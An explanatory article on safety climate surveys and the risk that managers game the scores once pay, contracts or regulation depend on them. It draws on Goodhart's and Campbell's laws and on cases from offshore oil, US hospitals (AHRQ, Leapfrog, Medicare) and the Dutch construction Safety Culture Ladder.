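# Safety climate scores as management targets and the risk of metric gaming

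## What a safety climate score is and what makes it a target

In a safety climate survey, staff rate how seriously their organisation takes safety. The organisation or its consultant turns the answers into a number, the climate score. Firms, hospitals, clients and regulators have used these scores as an early warning, so that if staff think output comes before safety, managers can find out before anyone gets hurt. Some have also tied pay, contracts or regulatory standing to the score or to a related culture rating.

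People disagree about whether organisations should set targets on safety climate scores. Some favour doing so. Others would have organisations measure the score but reward nobody for it, and a third group holds that no score should represent an organisation's safety culture at all. Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the score once somebody's interests depend on it. Boards, auditors and regulators who want evidence of safety culture from AI developers face the same question.

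### Climate and culture

Judge, Mosher and Simpson's *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate* traces the first formal definition of safety climate to Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist who published a study of 20 factories in 1980. He called it "a summary of molar perceptions that employees share about their work environment". "Molar" here refers to the overall impression that workers form from many small observations. Zohar wrote a 40-item questionnaire and found that workers in the same company tended to agree with one another. He also found that companies with higher average scores had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective, which supported the score with evidence from outside the questionnaire.

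In current usage, safety climate is how staff perceive, at a given time, the priority their organisation gives to safety. Safety culture is the set of shared and often unstated assumptions that shape how people there act on safety. Safety culture is the newer term, and Glendon and Stanton, in *Perspectives on safety culture*, date it to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. O'Neill, Wolfe and Holley (2015), in *Performance Measurement, Incentives and Organisational Culture*, repeat a comparison of culture to an organisation's personality and climate to its mood.

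Safety climate is easier to ask about than safety culture. Glendon and Stanton sort culture into three levels. Behaviour is at the surface, where anyone can observe it. Attitudes and perceptions are in the middle, and a researcher can infer them or ask about them. Core values are at the bottom and usually take long fieldwork to uncover. A climate questionnaire captures part of the middle level at one moment. It does poorly at the bottom level because people rarely notice what they take for granted, and because its author chose the questions in advance. On the second point, NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, argues that two organisations are unlikely to hold the same basic assumptions, so a fixed list of items will probably miss the ones that matter in either. For example, a standard form is unlikely to include an item about a night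 crew's assumption that nobody wakes the manager.

### From answers to a score

A typical item is a statement with five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the analyst codes from 1 to 5. Formats vary. The questionnaire that Glendon and Stanton describe has 58 items and a nine-point scale. Good items are hard to write. NOPSEMA gives the example "Safety is just as important as production". A worker who thinks safety matters more than production and a worker who thinks it matters less should both tick "disagree". Some people will also give their own view, and others the company's.

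Analysts first reverse any item on which agreement indicates a poor safety climate, by subtracting the answer from 6. They then usually summarise the answers as either the mean rating or the percentage that are favourable, meaning those coded 4 or 5.

Take an invented site with a crew of five and a crew of three, and a survey of two items.

| Worker | "My supervisor stops unsafe work" | "People here skip steps when the schedule is tight" | Second item, reversed | Worker's mean |
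|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew A, worker 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Crew A, worker 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Crew A, worker 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Crew A, worker 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Crew A, worker 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Crew B, worker 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Crew B, worker 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Crew B, worker 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |

With the second item reversed, the sixteen answers add up to 59, so the site's mean rating is 59/16, or about 3.7. Eleven of the sixteen answers, or 69 per cent, are favourable. But crew A has a mean of 4.3 and 100 per cent favourable answers, while crew B has a mean of 2.7 and 17 per cent favourable answers.

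Small choices in calculation can change these figures considerably. If head office averages the two crews' percentages instead of pooling the sixteen answers, the site gets 58 per cent and falls below a company benchmark of 65, which it would pass with pooling. The choice between mean and percentage also matters. If worker 6 thinks slightly better of the supervisor and moves from 3 to 4 on the first item, the favourable share rises to 75 per cent. If worker 7 moves from 2 to 3 instead, the mean rises by the same amount but the percentage does not change. A manager with a percentage target therefore has more to gain from improving the views of lukewarm workers than those of the most worried.

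The score can also change when people decline to answer. If workers 6 and 7 had left the form blank, eleven of twelve answers (92 per cent) would have been favourable, even though the site had not changed. This is called nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the people who do not answer differ from those who do.

A site score may not describe a climate at all. Neal and Griffin, in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, reserve the terms "group climate" and "organisational climate" for perceptions that people share, and the invented site's 69 per cent fits neither crew. Such splits also occur in real organisations. In *Multilevel model of safety climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found meaningful differences between work groups inside a single organisation, which they attributed to supervisors' discretion. They also found that the organisation's overall climate affected safety behaviour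 entirely through the climate in the work group. An average across groups can therefore hide the group climates through which the effect occurs. O'Neill and colleagues recommend publishing the degree of agreement within and between groups alongside the overall result.

A benchmark is a score to compare with, such as last year's, a sister site's, or the average of an industry database. Both scores must come from the same items. Kines et al. (2011) report that earlier research had largely failed to find common dimensions across climate questionnaires and that their contents were generally inconsistent. A score of 75 per cent on one questionnaire may therefore be higher than 69 per cent on another only because its items are easier.

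### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers want a climate score largely because injury rates have shortcomings. An injury rate is a lagging indicator, a count of harm that has already occurred. It comes too late to protect the people who were injured, and at a small site a year without injuries may be luck. A leading indicator should signal safety performance before harm occurs. Inspection findings and overdue maintenance can be leading indicators, and advocates of climate surveys consider the climate score one too.

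How well a safety climate score qualifies as a leading indicator is open to argument. O'Neill and colleagues call a valid, well-constructed climate survey a robust leading indicator, based on research across countries and industries. But they also cite evidence that past injuries predict the score better than the score predicts future injuries, and that the link weakens as time passes after the survey. Workers who have seen a colleague hurt rate their employer's safety lower, so the score is partly a lagging indicator.

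NOPSEMA is more sceptical. It puts the typical correlation between survey scores and injury rates at about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the other, and it notes that a correlation does not show the direction of cause. It adds that low injury rates preceded the disasters at Longford, Texas City and Macondo, so a score that tracked injuries perfectly might still give no warning of an explosion. Climate scores seem to have a modest record as indicators of everyday injuries and no established record for rare catastrophes.

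### What hangs on the score

A target is a level on a measure that someone expects a person or organisation to reach, with or without a reward. Stakes are what that person or organisation stands to gain or lose depending on the score. The same survey can have very different stakes depending on who sees the result and what they do with it.

When a safety climate score is used for private diagnosis, a site manager surveys the crews, goes through the results with them and fixes what they complain about. A low score does the manager little harm and may even help to win money for repairs. Benchmarking compares sites, so the manager of the lowest-scoring site has to explain the result. When the score goes into a board report, directors use it to judge executives. When a company puts it on a manager's scorecard, the list of measures in an annual review, the manager is judged on it personally, often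 against a target.

A company may tie part of a bonus to the score. A client may require a minimum score from its contractors, which puts a whole firm's income at risk, along with the jobs of the people filling in the survey. A regulator may consider the score when deciding how far to trust an operator or how often to inspect it. More people generally have more to lose as the score's use moves from a private survey to contracts and licensing, though a humiliating place in a published ranking may hurt more than a small cut in a bonus.

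Managers have most of the direct stake in a safety climate score, but the score comes from their subordinates, over whom they have considerable power. O'Neill and colleagues, who adapted a standard scheme for designing performance systems, ask among other things whether the incentives work against honest reporting. That question is important here because a safety climate score consists entirely of reports.

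### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists stated the general worry in the 1970s, though neither was writing about safety. Central banks were then trying to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each had picked the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

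In his own later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the line humorous and throwaway, and says it rested on limited observation with no deeper analysis. Retellings tend to omit his further point that authorities who have set a target often want to show success, so they may not intervene when they see somebody manipulating the result. The pressure to distort a measure can therefore come from the people who check it as well as from the people it concerns.

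The American psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one experiment he cited, schools in Texarkana paid contractors to teach struggling pupils, with payment based on gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring learning and the teaching got worse.

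Campbell expected that once respondents knew what an opinion survey would decide, there would be campaigns to make them answer in particular ways and efforts comparable to stuffing a ballot box. He also expected respondents to exaggerate their complaints. Attaching stakes to a score can therefore lower it as well as raise it, for instance when staff use a survey to bargain with management.

The wording that most people now quote as Goodhart's came two decades later, from an anthropologist writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern, 1997, *'Improving ratings'*). Strathern's version is catchier than the original and makes a stronger claim, because Goodhart wrote only of a tendency.

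Applied to climate scores, Goodhart's law implies that the modest correlation with injuries may shrink once managers have to reach a target score. Campbell's law implies that the survey could also damage the climate itself, which would be worse. A worker whose supervisor has coached him on his answers learns that candour is unwelcome, and may also keep quiet about a faulty valve. Neither man offered a proof, and Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal. Neither law specifies how high the stakes must be before these problems start, so that has to come from evidence about the scores.

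### Three ways a score can rise

Suppose the invented site's score rises from 69 to 88 per cent favourable in a year. Staff may have changed their answers without changing their opinions. NOPSEMA lists influences on how honestly people respond, including whether they believe the survey is anonymous, what they expect to come of it, and any "priming" beforehand. Nonresponse can also change the score without anyone changing their mind, because it changes whose answers are counted. In either case, the score has failed as a measure of climate.

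Perceptions may also have improved while the work stayed the same. A persuasive chief executive or staff turnover can cause this. NOPSEMA describes a hypothetical maintenance crew that is evenly divided over its safety management system. The newcomers like it because they have known no other, while the veterans dislike it because they have worked with better ones. If the veterans leave and more newcomers replace them, the crew's rating will rise with no change to the system. The higher score is accurate, because climate consists of perceptions and the crew's perceptions are more favourable, but it would be a mistake to take it as a sign that the plant is safer.

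A safety climate score can rise because working conditions and management decisions improved and staff noticed. For example, the company hired more fitters, a supervisor stopped a job without being punished for it, and workers' survey answers reflected these changes. Only a score that rises this way is earned. A score that rises without a matching improvement in working conditions is managed, whether or not anyone intended it. Gaming is narrower, and means deliberately raising a score without improving what it should measure. A manager who runs a poster campaign and sincerely believes in it can end up with a managed score without gaming it.

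Real cases mix these together, and the score alone is not enough to separate them. Glendon and Stanton compared surveys of one industrial organisation from 1994 and 1997 and found significant improvement on seven of the questionnaire's eight factors. They also had site observations and a separate analysis of human error, but still called their conclusions tentative. Work pressure was one of the factors that improved, yet staff in 1997 reported having too few people and too little time for the job.

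## How firms, hospitals and clients adopted climate scores

Companies, hospitals and their clients took up safety climate surveys over about thirty years, often after a disaster. Some schemes reward an organisation for running a survey, others for acting on the answers, and a few for the scores themselves. A hospital that gets credit for running a survey gains nothing directly from favourable answers, so it has less reason to influence them than a contractor who needs a certain rating to keep a job.

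### Offshore operators and refiners

The British offshore oil industry was an early user of climate scores. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and over the next decade operators and regulators looked for ways to spot weaknesses before an accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published a ready-made climate survey in 1997. Researchers at Loughborough University worked with offshore companies on a toolkit that combined a questionnaire with interviews and observation. A team at the University of Aberdeen surveyed 13 installations in 1998 and 1999 so that operators could compare themselves with one another. The Executive's survey and the Loughborough toolkit were for diagnosis, and none of the three came with a payment for a high score.

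Since 2001, Norway's offshore regulator has sent its own questionnaire to the country's offshore workforce every two years. It publishes results for the industry as a whole, so an individual company has little to gain by influencing them.

By the early 2010s the practice was normal in Australia too. When NOPSEMA asked facility operators in 2012–13 what they were doing to improve safety, 78 per cent of participating organisations said they regularly ran perception surveys. The figure doesn't show whether they discussed the results with their crews, filed them away or put them on a manager's scorecard.

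Many of these surveys were commercial products. According to NOPSEMA, suppliers who "tailor" them rarely change the existing questions, because that would invalidate the statistical testing behind the survey. Instead, they add questions about the client's own operations and leave the answers out of the main analysis. This keeps scores comparable between companies, but the score a company benchmarks then comes from the questions least specific to its own hazards.

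The best-known survey in the oil industry followed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured about 180. At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The Baker Panel surveyed the workforce at all five of BP's US refineries and reported in January 2007. The panel asked workers about process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases, rather than about injuries such as falls and cut hands. It concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

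The panel used the survey alongside interviews and technical reviews of the plants. It judged that the Cherry Point refinery had a very positive and trusting environment, while BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. BP's managers had their reputations at stake, but the panel ran the survey only once, and nobody had set a target for the result.

Following the Baker Panel's example, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-funded body within the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, included process safety culture among the leading metrics it suggested in its guidance and offered a survey as a way to measure it. A company that followed this guidance would repeat the survey and track the results, so a method from an accident inquiry became a routine performance measure.

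### The US hospital survey

In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in US hospitals and called on hospitals to build a culture of safety. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released a staff survey in 2004 and later opened a database so that hospitals could compare their results. AHRQ calls the survey one of patient safety culture, but it collects staff perceptions and so measures climate.

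AHRQ released a second version of its hospital survey in 2019, with 32 items grouped into ten areas. The areas include whether staff speak up when they see something unsafe and whether there are enough people for the workload. *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Famolaro, Hare and colleagues, 2021) reported the first database results for this version. The database held 87,856 responses from 172 hospitals that had volunteered their data, out of more than 6,000 registered US hospitals. Other hospitals were still using the first version, which had a separate database.

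Overall, 40 per cent of the staff who received the survey answered it. Response rates at individual hospitals ranged from 6 to 98 per cent, so the risk of nonresponse bias differs greatly between hospitals. The database averages hospitals' percentages instead of pooling all the answers, because culture is considered a property of a group. Hospitals with 400 or more beds made up 15 per cent of the hospitals but supplied 42 per cent of respondents, so pooling would have given them nearly three times the weight that averaging does.

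A hospital that submits its survey data to AHRQ can see how it compares with others, and its managers decide how to use the comparison. AHRQ does not reward a high score. Pressure on hospitals to survey their staff comes from elsewhere, including the Leapfrog Group and Medicare.

### Leapfrog and Medicare

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit organisation that large employers founded to push for safer hospital care, runs a voluntary hospital survey and publishes safety grades. In editions from the early 2020s, the survey's section on culture measurement gave hospitals credit for surveying staff with a validated questionnaire, comparing the results with other hospitals and reporting them to the board. It also gave credit for judging senior leaders on the response rate and on their use of the results. Hospitals could therefore earn this credit without tying leaders' appraisals to favourable answers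 from staff. The response rate is still a target, and managers can chase it by pestering people, but a higher rate tends to leave less room for nonresponse bias.

The Leapfrog Group has a separate measure for leadership. Its 2026 description, *Effective Leadership to Prevent Errors*, includes regular board conversations about safety, a budget for safety programmes and "incorporating system performance into performance reviews and compensation". The description does not specify that pay should depend on a culture survey score, so a hospital could presumably meet the pay element by using an infection rate instead.

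Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, introduced its Patient Safety Structural Measure for the 2025 reporting year. It is "structural" because it records what a hospital has in place rather than how its patients fare. Hospitals in Medicare's two main inpatient quality reporting programmes, one of them for certain cancer hospitals, must complete it, according to *Patient Safety Structural Measure (PSSM)*, a page from the CDC, the federal public health agency that collects the answers.

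The measure has five domains with five statements each. The hospital attests "yes" or "no" to every statement and earns one point for each domain where it can attest "yes" to all five, for a maximum score of five. According to a quick reference guide from CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, there are no partial points, so a hospital that satisfies four statements in every domain scores zero. Under the guide, a hospital can also attest "yes" if it met the statement at any time in the calendar year.

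The third domain covers the culture survey. AHRQ's *Resources by the CMS Patient Safety Structural Measure Domains* summarises the statement as "A hospital-wide culture of safety survey is conducted". Under the wording CMS adopted in 2024, the hospital must use a validated questionnaire every one or two years, with shorter surveys of selected units in between. It must also share the results with its board and staff and use them to guide changes in individual units. Medicare gives credit for running the survey and acting on the results, so a hospital can attest "yes" however low its scores are.

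Two other statements concern the governing board. Under the May 2025 specifications from CMS (2025), safety topics, which can include culture of safety, must take up at least 20 per cent of the regular agenda and discussion time at meetings of the senior governing board. The attestation form, CDC's *Patient Safety Structural Measure*, also has a statement that the board "includes patient safety metrics to inform annual leadership performance reviews and compensation". Medicare leaves the choice of metrics to the hospital, so a board may use the climate score but does not have to.

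The direct financial penalty is for failing to report. A hospital must take part in the main quality reporting programme to get Medicare's full annual payment increase, which is based on the projected rise in hospital costs. By law, a hospital that fails to report loses a quarter of that projected rise. CMS (2026) put the rise at 3.2 per cent for fiscal year 2027, so the loss would be 0.8 percentage points. A hospital that truthfully attests "no" to all 25 statements has still reported, and keeps the full increase. However, a low score may embarrass the hospital, which supplies the answers itself. Any gaming would therefore more likely involve the attestation than the survey, because survey results don't count towards the measure.

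### Bonus plans

Hospital executives' pay increasingly depends in part on safety. *How 371 health systems determine executive performance incentive pay*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey of US systems by SullivanCotter, a pay consultancy. The share of systems using a patient safety measure in their annual incentive plans rose from 35 per cent in 2019 to 61 per cent in 2024, the largest rise of any category listed.

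These figures do not show how many systems pay for a climate score, because a patient safety measure could be an infection rate, a count of serious events or a survey result. The same survey has a "people" category, which grew from 59 to 73 per cent and includes workforce engagement and staff turnover. An employer might put a culture survey in that category. An engagement survey may share some questions with a culture survey, but whether staff feel committed to their employer is a different question from whether they think safety comes first.

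Score-linked pay is therefore poorly documented in the hospital sector. Neither SullivanCotter's categories nor the Leapfrog and Medicare rules identify an employer that pays on a climate score or give a typical weight for one in a bonus. The temptation to game the score depends heavily on that weight. If safety makes up 20 per cent of a bonus and the climate score a quarter of that, the score decides 5 per cent of the bonus, and a manager might reasonably spend the effort elsewhere. The temptation is much stronger if missing a minimum score cancels the whole bonus. Financial incentives can also come through a contractor's fee, as they did at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, and their effect also depends on the terms.

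### The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder

The clearest large-scale case of an organisation's income depending on a culture rating comes from Dutch construction, which uses the Safety Culture Ladder. Auditors interview a company's people, watch them work, and then place the company on one of five steps. The Ladder is not a climate survey, but like a climate score, it reduces something complicated to a number that a buyer can put into a contract.

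ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, started the Safety Culture Ladder with some of its contractors in July 2012. In 2016 it handed the Ladder to NEN, the Dutch standards institute, which opened it to other industries (NEN, *Safety Culture Ladder Manual*, 2023). The Ladder's five steps come from a model by the psychologists Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Patrick Hudson. A company at step 1 sees no point in spending time on prevention because it believes it has no mishaps. A company at step 3, which Hudson called "calculative", has working safety systems and applies them consistently.

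A company first assesses itself against the published criteria. Two auditors then check its assessment through interviews, observation and site visits. They rate many criteria as "completely" (100 points), "largely" (80), "partly" (40) or "not" (0) met, and others as yes or no. The scheme groups the criteria into six areas and gives more weight to leadership, communication and the handling of deviations.

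Each step builds on those below it. To reach step 3, a company must have met the requirements for step 2 and must score at least 80 per cent of the 7,850 points available up to step 3, or 6,280, with at least 70 per cent in each area. A company whose auditors choose "largely" throughout would score exactly 80 per cent and pass, but with a single "partly" it would fail unless higher marks elsewhere made up the difference. Near the threshold, the result can depend heavily on how an auditor interprets a handful of interviews.

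The Ladder became a general requirement for doing business through the Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw, a safety code that Dutch construction clients and contractors have signed. According to the code's guidance on tenders, *Handreiking Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen 2026* (2026), the signatories required step 2 from the companies they hired as of 1 January 2022, and the minimum is step 3 as of 1 July 2026. The increase may have come later than planned, since an early timetable that van Vulpen presented to the industry seems to put step 3 at the start of 2023.

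Snoeijer and Velsink (2026), in *Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen*, describe how level 2 differs from level 3 for companies that have to move up. A company at level 2 reacts after an incident, looks for someone to blame and treats safety as management's business. A company at level 3 investigates incidents systematically, looks at its procedures and expects everyone to report incidents and deviations. A company that moved up by changing how its people work in these ways would have earned its higher rating.

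The rule affects many companies besides the signatories. It applies to contracts worth €100,000 or more, excluding VAT, and a main contractor must check that its subcontractors and suppliers also qualify. It covers architects and engineers when their designs affect safety on site, but not suppliers who only deliver materials to the gate. Companies with fewer than five workers are exempt, but hired staff count towards the total, so an owner who regularly brings in the same freelancers may need a certificate. When companies bid together, the group takes the level of its lowest-ranked member.

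A company without proof can still win work. Snoeijer and Velsink describe a 90-day grace period after the award for companies that already have an audit booked. If the proof does not arrive, the client can declare the contractor in default and stop the work, or end the contract if there is no prospect of a quick remedy. A contractor in the grace period has already hired people and ordered materials but still has to pass the audit.

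Evidence requirements changed along with the level. According to the trade association Techniek Nederland (2026), the proof a company needed in 2022 depended on a risk matrix, and an approved self-assessment was one option. The 2026 guidance no longer uses the matrix or lists self-assessment, so companies now need an outside audit, although smaller firms can use a lighter version.

The list of accepted certificates has also grown. Governance Code Veiligheid in de Bouw's *Handreiking Veiligheid in Aanbestedingen* (2022) named the Ladder in its subtitle. The January 2026 edition referred to "levels" instead so that other schemes could qualify later, though it said there was no known equivalent yet. By July, Snoeijer and Velsink listed VCA-MAX, a certificate from another Dutch safety scheme, as acceptable for companies with 5 to 250 staff, except on ProRail work. Competition may make certification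 cheaper, but it also gives contractors a reason to choose the easier scheme. Clients who accept "level 3" on either certificate assume that the two schemes measure the same thing.

The signatories agreed not to use the rating to choose the winning bid. A contractor therefore needs level 3 to do the work but gains no advantage over a level 3 rival by reaching level 4, which weakens its incentive to improve beyond level 3. ProRail is the exception, as it told suppliers in a letter from before July 2021 that recognised track contractors and engineering firms received an advantage in the award if they held a certificate at level 2 or higher. It already required at least level 3 from some other groups, such as firms that protect track workers.

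Clients can also use the Ladder earlier, when they decide which companies may bid. Gemeente Utrecht's *Opgave selectiecriterium 3* (2026), a form the city used for a tender in April 2026, gave companies on higher steps a better rating, though applicants could offer equivalent measures instead. Every extra step therefore helps an applicant, whereas under the code only one step does. Contractors who work for both kinds of client face both incentives with the same certificate.

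### What each scheme rewards

The American hospital schemes mainly give credit for running a survey and using it, while the Dutch schemes give credit for the rating. The stakes are also much higher in the Dutch schemes, where a company that falls short can lose a contract.

| Case | Date | Measure | What earns the reward | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore toolkits and benchmarking | Late 1990s | Climate survey | No formal reward | Comparison with other installations |
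| Australian offshore operators | 2012–13 | Perception surveys, run regularly by 78% | Unknown | Varied by operator |
| Baker Panel at BP | 2006–07 | Process safety culture survey | No reward | BP's reputation |
| US federal hospital survey | From 2004 | Climate survey with a comparative database | No reward | Comparison with other hospitals |
| Leapfrog, culture measurement | Early 2020s | Climate survey | Running it, response rate and acting on results | Published grade and leaders' appraisals |
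| Leapfrog, leadership | 2026 | Leadership practices | Using safety performance in reviews and pay | Public standing |
| Medicare structural measure | From 2025 | 25 statements, one on a culture survey | Points for running the survey and acting on results, among other practices; payment for reporting | Public standing and part of the annual payment increase |
| US health system bonuses | 61% of systems in 2024 | Patient safety measures of any kind | Safety results; use of climate scores unknown | Executive pay |
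| ProRail tenders | Ladder launched 2012 | Audited rating | The rating | Advantage in the award, or eligibility |
| Dutch construction code | Step 2 from 2022, step 3 from July 2026 | Audited rating | Reaching the minimum | Keeping the contract |
| Utrecht tender | April 2026 | Audited rating | A higher step | Better chance of being invited to bid |

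## The case for setting targets on climate scores

Supporters of targets want managers to be accountable for the climate score itself, not only for running the survey. Few say so directly in print, but Blair and O'Toole, two American professors of safety, come close in *Leading Measures* (2010). They want leading indicators, including perception surveys, to make up at least 80 per cent of a site's safety measures, and they recommend using the chosen measures in managers' evaluations.

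The full argument, which also draws on other people's work, has four premises. Injury counts are too small to show how well one manager is doing. Rewarding low counts discourages people from reporting injuries. Staff work out what matters from what their leaders measure and reward. Climate scores predict harm to some extent.

### Too few injuries to judge a manager by

Take an invented site of about 200 workers that averages four recordable injuries a year. Under US rules a recordable injury is, roughly, one that needs more than first aid or keeps somebody off their normal work. If injuries happen independently and the underlying risk is steady, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k injuries in a year is

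P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Suppose the manager cuts the site's average from four injuries a year to three. With λ = 3, the site still has a 35 per cent chance of four or more injuries next year. Comparing one year with the last is even less reliable, because last year's count also depended on luck. The table compares this manager with one at an identical site who changed nothing.

| Injuries compared with last year | Manager who cut the risk by a quarter | Manager who changed nothing |
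|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 57% | 43% |
| The same | 14% | 14% |
| More | 28% | 43% |

The first manager would earn a bonus for beating last year's count slightly more than half the time, and the second slightly less than half. Head office would need about 55 years of records from before the change and another 55 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test.

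*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to the total recordable incident rate, the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. One of its example companies has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4. Another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8, and looks nearly twice as safe. But the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 and 0.54 to 1.19 respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

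They also analysed records from ten construction companies and found that past rates had reasonable power to predict future ones only with more than 100 months of data. They concluded that firms using the rate to evaluate performance are probably rewarding random variation. They report 3.26 trillion hours of data, which can't be right because ten companies would have needed over 100 million full-time workers for 15 years, but the Poisson argument doesn't depend on that figure.

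The case for setting targets on climate scores is strongest for a single site in a single year. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, a British trade magazine article, cites US mining research in which injury records from a very large dataset predicted future fatal events. A whole industry can have enough injuries to distinguish that pattern from random variation, but a site with four injuries a year does not.

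A climate survey provides more data than an injury count. If 200 workers answer 30 items each, the site has 6,000 answers instead of four injuries, although one person's answers tend to be correlated and so don't count as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If individual workers' average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale, the margin of error on the site's mean is about 0.08 with 200 respondents and 0.26 with 20.

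Whether that is precise enough depends on how much sites differ. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, by Bergman, Payne and colleagues, reports a 2007 survey of 42 sites of a multinational chemical manufacturer. The site means averaged 4.09 out of five, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. A margin of 0.26 would be larger than most of the differences between sites like these, so the small-numbers problem remains at small sites.

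Even at a large site, a manager may need to raise the score only slightly to reach a target. If the 42 site means follow a bell curve, an average site could reach the top quarter by gaining about 0.14 points, which would happen if one worker in seven rated every item one point higher. Either better supervision or speaking to workers in a friendly way before the survey could produce that gain.

### Moving rewards away from injury counts

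GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes two kinds of incentive programme. Rate-based programmes reward workers for low rates of reported injuries and illnesses, while behaviour-based ones reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. GAO estimated that 22 per cent of US manufacturers had a rate-based programme in 2010 and 14 per cent had a behaviour-based one. BP's Texas City refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low injury and illness rates before the 2005 explosion.

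The objection to rate-based rewards is that people can earn them by not reporting injuries. The mining magazine article *Why miners report or do not report safety relevant information*, published in E&MJ, describes safety culture assessments by a US federal research institute. Four of the five mines assessed gave every miner a reward if nobody reported an injury over a set period, such as a month. Under that scheme, a miner who reports a sprained wrist on the 29th loses the reward for everyone.

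There is less direct evidence that such schemes suppress reporting than safety experts' confidence suggests. GAO found only two studies that had tested for an effect on reporting, and neither found one. However, *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, cites a study in which some workers said they would rather take the reward for having no lost-time injuries than report one.

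Another systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, describes a study of insurance premiums on farms. Injury claims fell, but claims for injuries that disabled someone for 30 days or more did not. Minor injuries are easier to leave unreported than serious ones, and the reviewers considered the result consistent with some underreporting.

In a 2026 article, WorldatWork, an association of pay professionals, argued that "transparency competes with compensation" when a bonus depends on having no incidents. It drew the usual conclusion that employers should instead reward leading indicators such as completed training, hazard reports, participation in inspections and finished corrective actions. Employers would still review injury rates, but nobody's pay would depend on them.

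Climate scores are not on WorldatWork's list, and its reasoning only partly supports adding them. WorldatWork wants to reward actions that people control rather than outcomes they can't fully control. A manager can get an overdue repair done but can only influence what 200 people think about safety, so the climate score is still an outcome for the manager, even though it may come before an injury.

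Supporters can answer that managers have a good deal of influence over climate, and that counts of activities don't measure how well the activities are done. A safety meeting adds one to the tally whether or not the crew pays attention. Blair and O'Toole describe an oil-drilling project that addressed this by having someone judge the quality of the meetings, including the leader's competence and whether employees took part. A climate survey can collect the views of the people who attended. This seems to be the best reason for preferring a climate score to a tally of meetings.

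Blair and O'Toole's other main example, a large US brewery, shows how strongly people can respond to a small incentive. The brewery scored safety out of 100 points: 60 for individual participation, 20 for team participation, five for compliance training and 15 for injury rates. Although compliance training was worth only five points, participation in it rose from about 39 per cent of 2,000 employees to more than 99 per cent.

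On several occasions, the brewery also worked more than a million hours without a lost-time injury, but 2,000 full-time employees work that many in about three months. The attendance figures are better evidence that the scorecard changed what people did, and attendance was what the brewery rewarded. A company with a climate target would be rewarding favourable survey answers.

Moving the reward to climate scores may therefore only lead managers to game those scores instead. Managers already have ways to make other safety figures look better. Bergman and colleagues suspected that site managers in their study might find it more comfortable to log an event as a "learning event" than as a "near miss", and they mention no bonus for doing so. A climate score may be easier to inflate than a count of serious injuries, because injuries can be checked against hospital records, but there is no record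 to show whether someone who answered "agree" meant it. However, raising a large site's average takes dozens of people, while one manager can misclassify an injury alone.

### What staff conclude from a target

The most ambitious argument is that a target can improve the climate as well as measure it. O'Neill and colleagues take the idea from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture, who held that leaders influence people through what they "systematically pay attention to", including what they measure and reward. If a site director asks about output every morning but about safety only once a year, the crew can tell that output matters more to the director.

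Suppose the director now has a climate target. To reach it, she has to find out why the night shift gave such low marks. The shift says that supervisors let jobs start without permits, so she stops this. The crew notices and rates the site higher next time. The higher score reflects a real improvement, and without the target the director might never have asked about the low marks.

Large companies often say that they value safety culture but do not report on safety climate. *Safety Performance Measurement in Environmental, Social & Governance Frameworks* (Hallowell, Oguz Erkal et al., 2024) examined 40 corporate sustainability reports from 2021, mostly by construction and energy companies. Ninety per cent of the reports mentioned culture as a safety value and 80 per cent gave a recordable injury rate, but only 15 per cent covered safety climate. This was a convenience sample, so other companies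 may differ. The paper recommends tracking climate scores alongside several other measures, on the principle that a company's metrics should match its values, but it does not go as far as recommending bonuses based on the scores.

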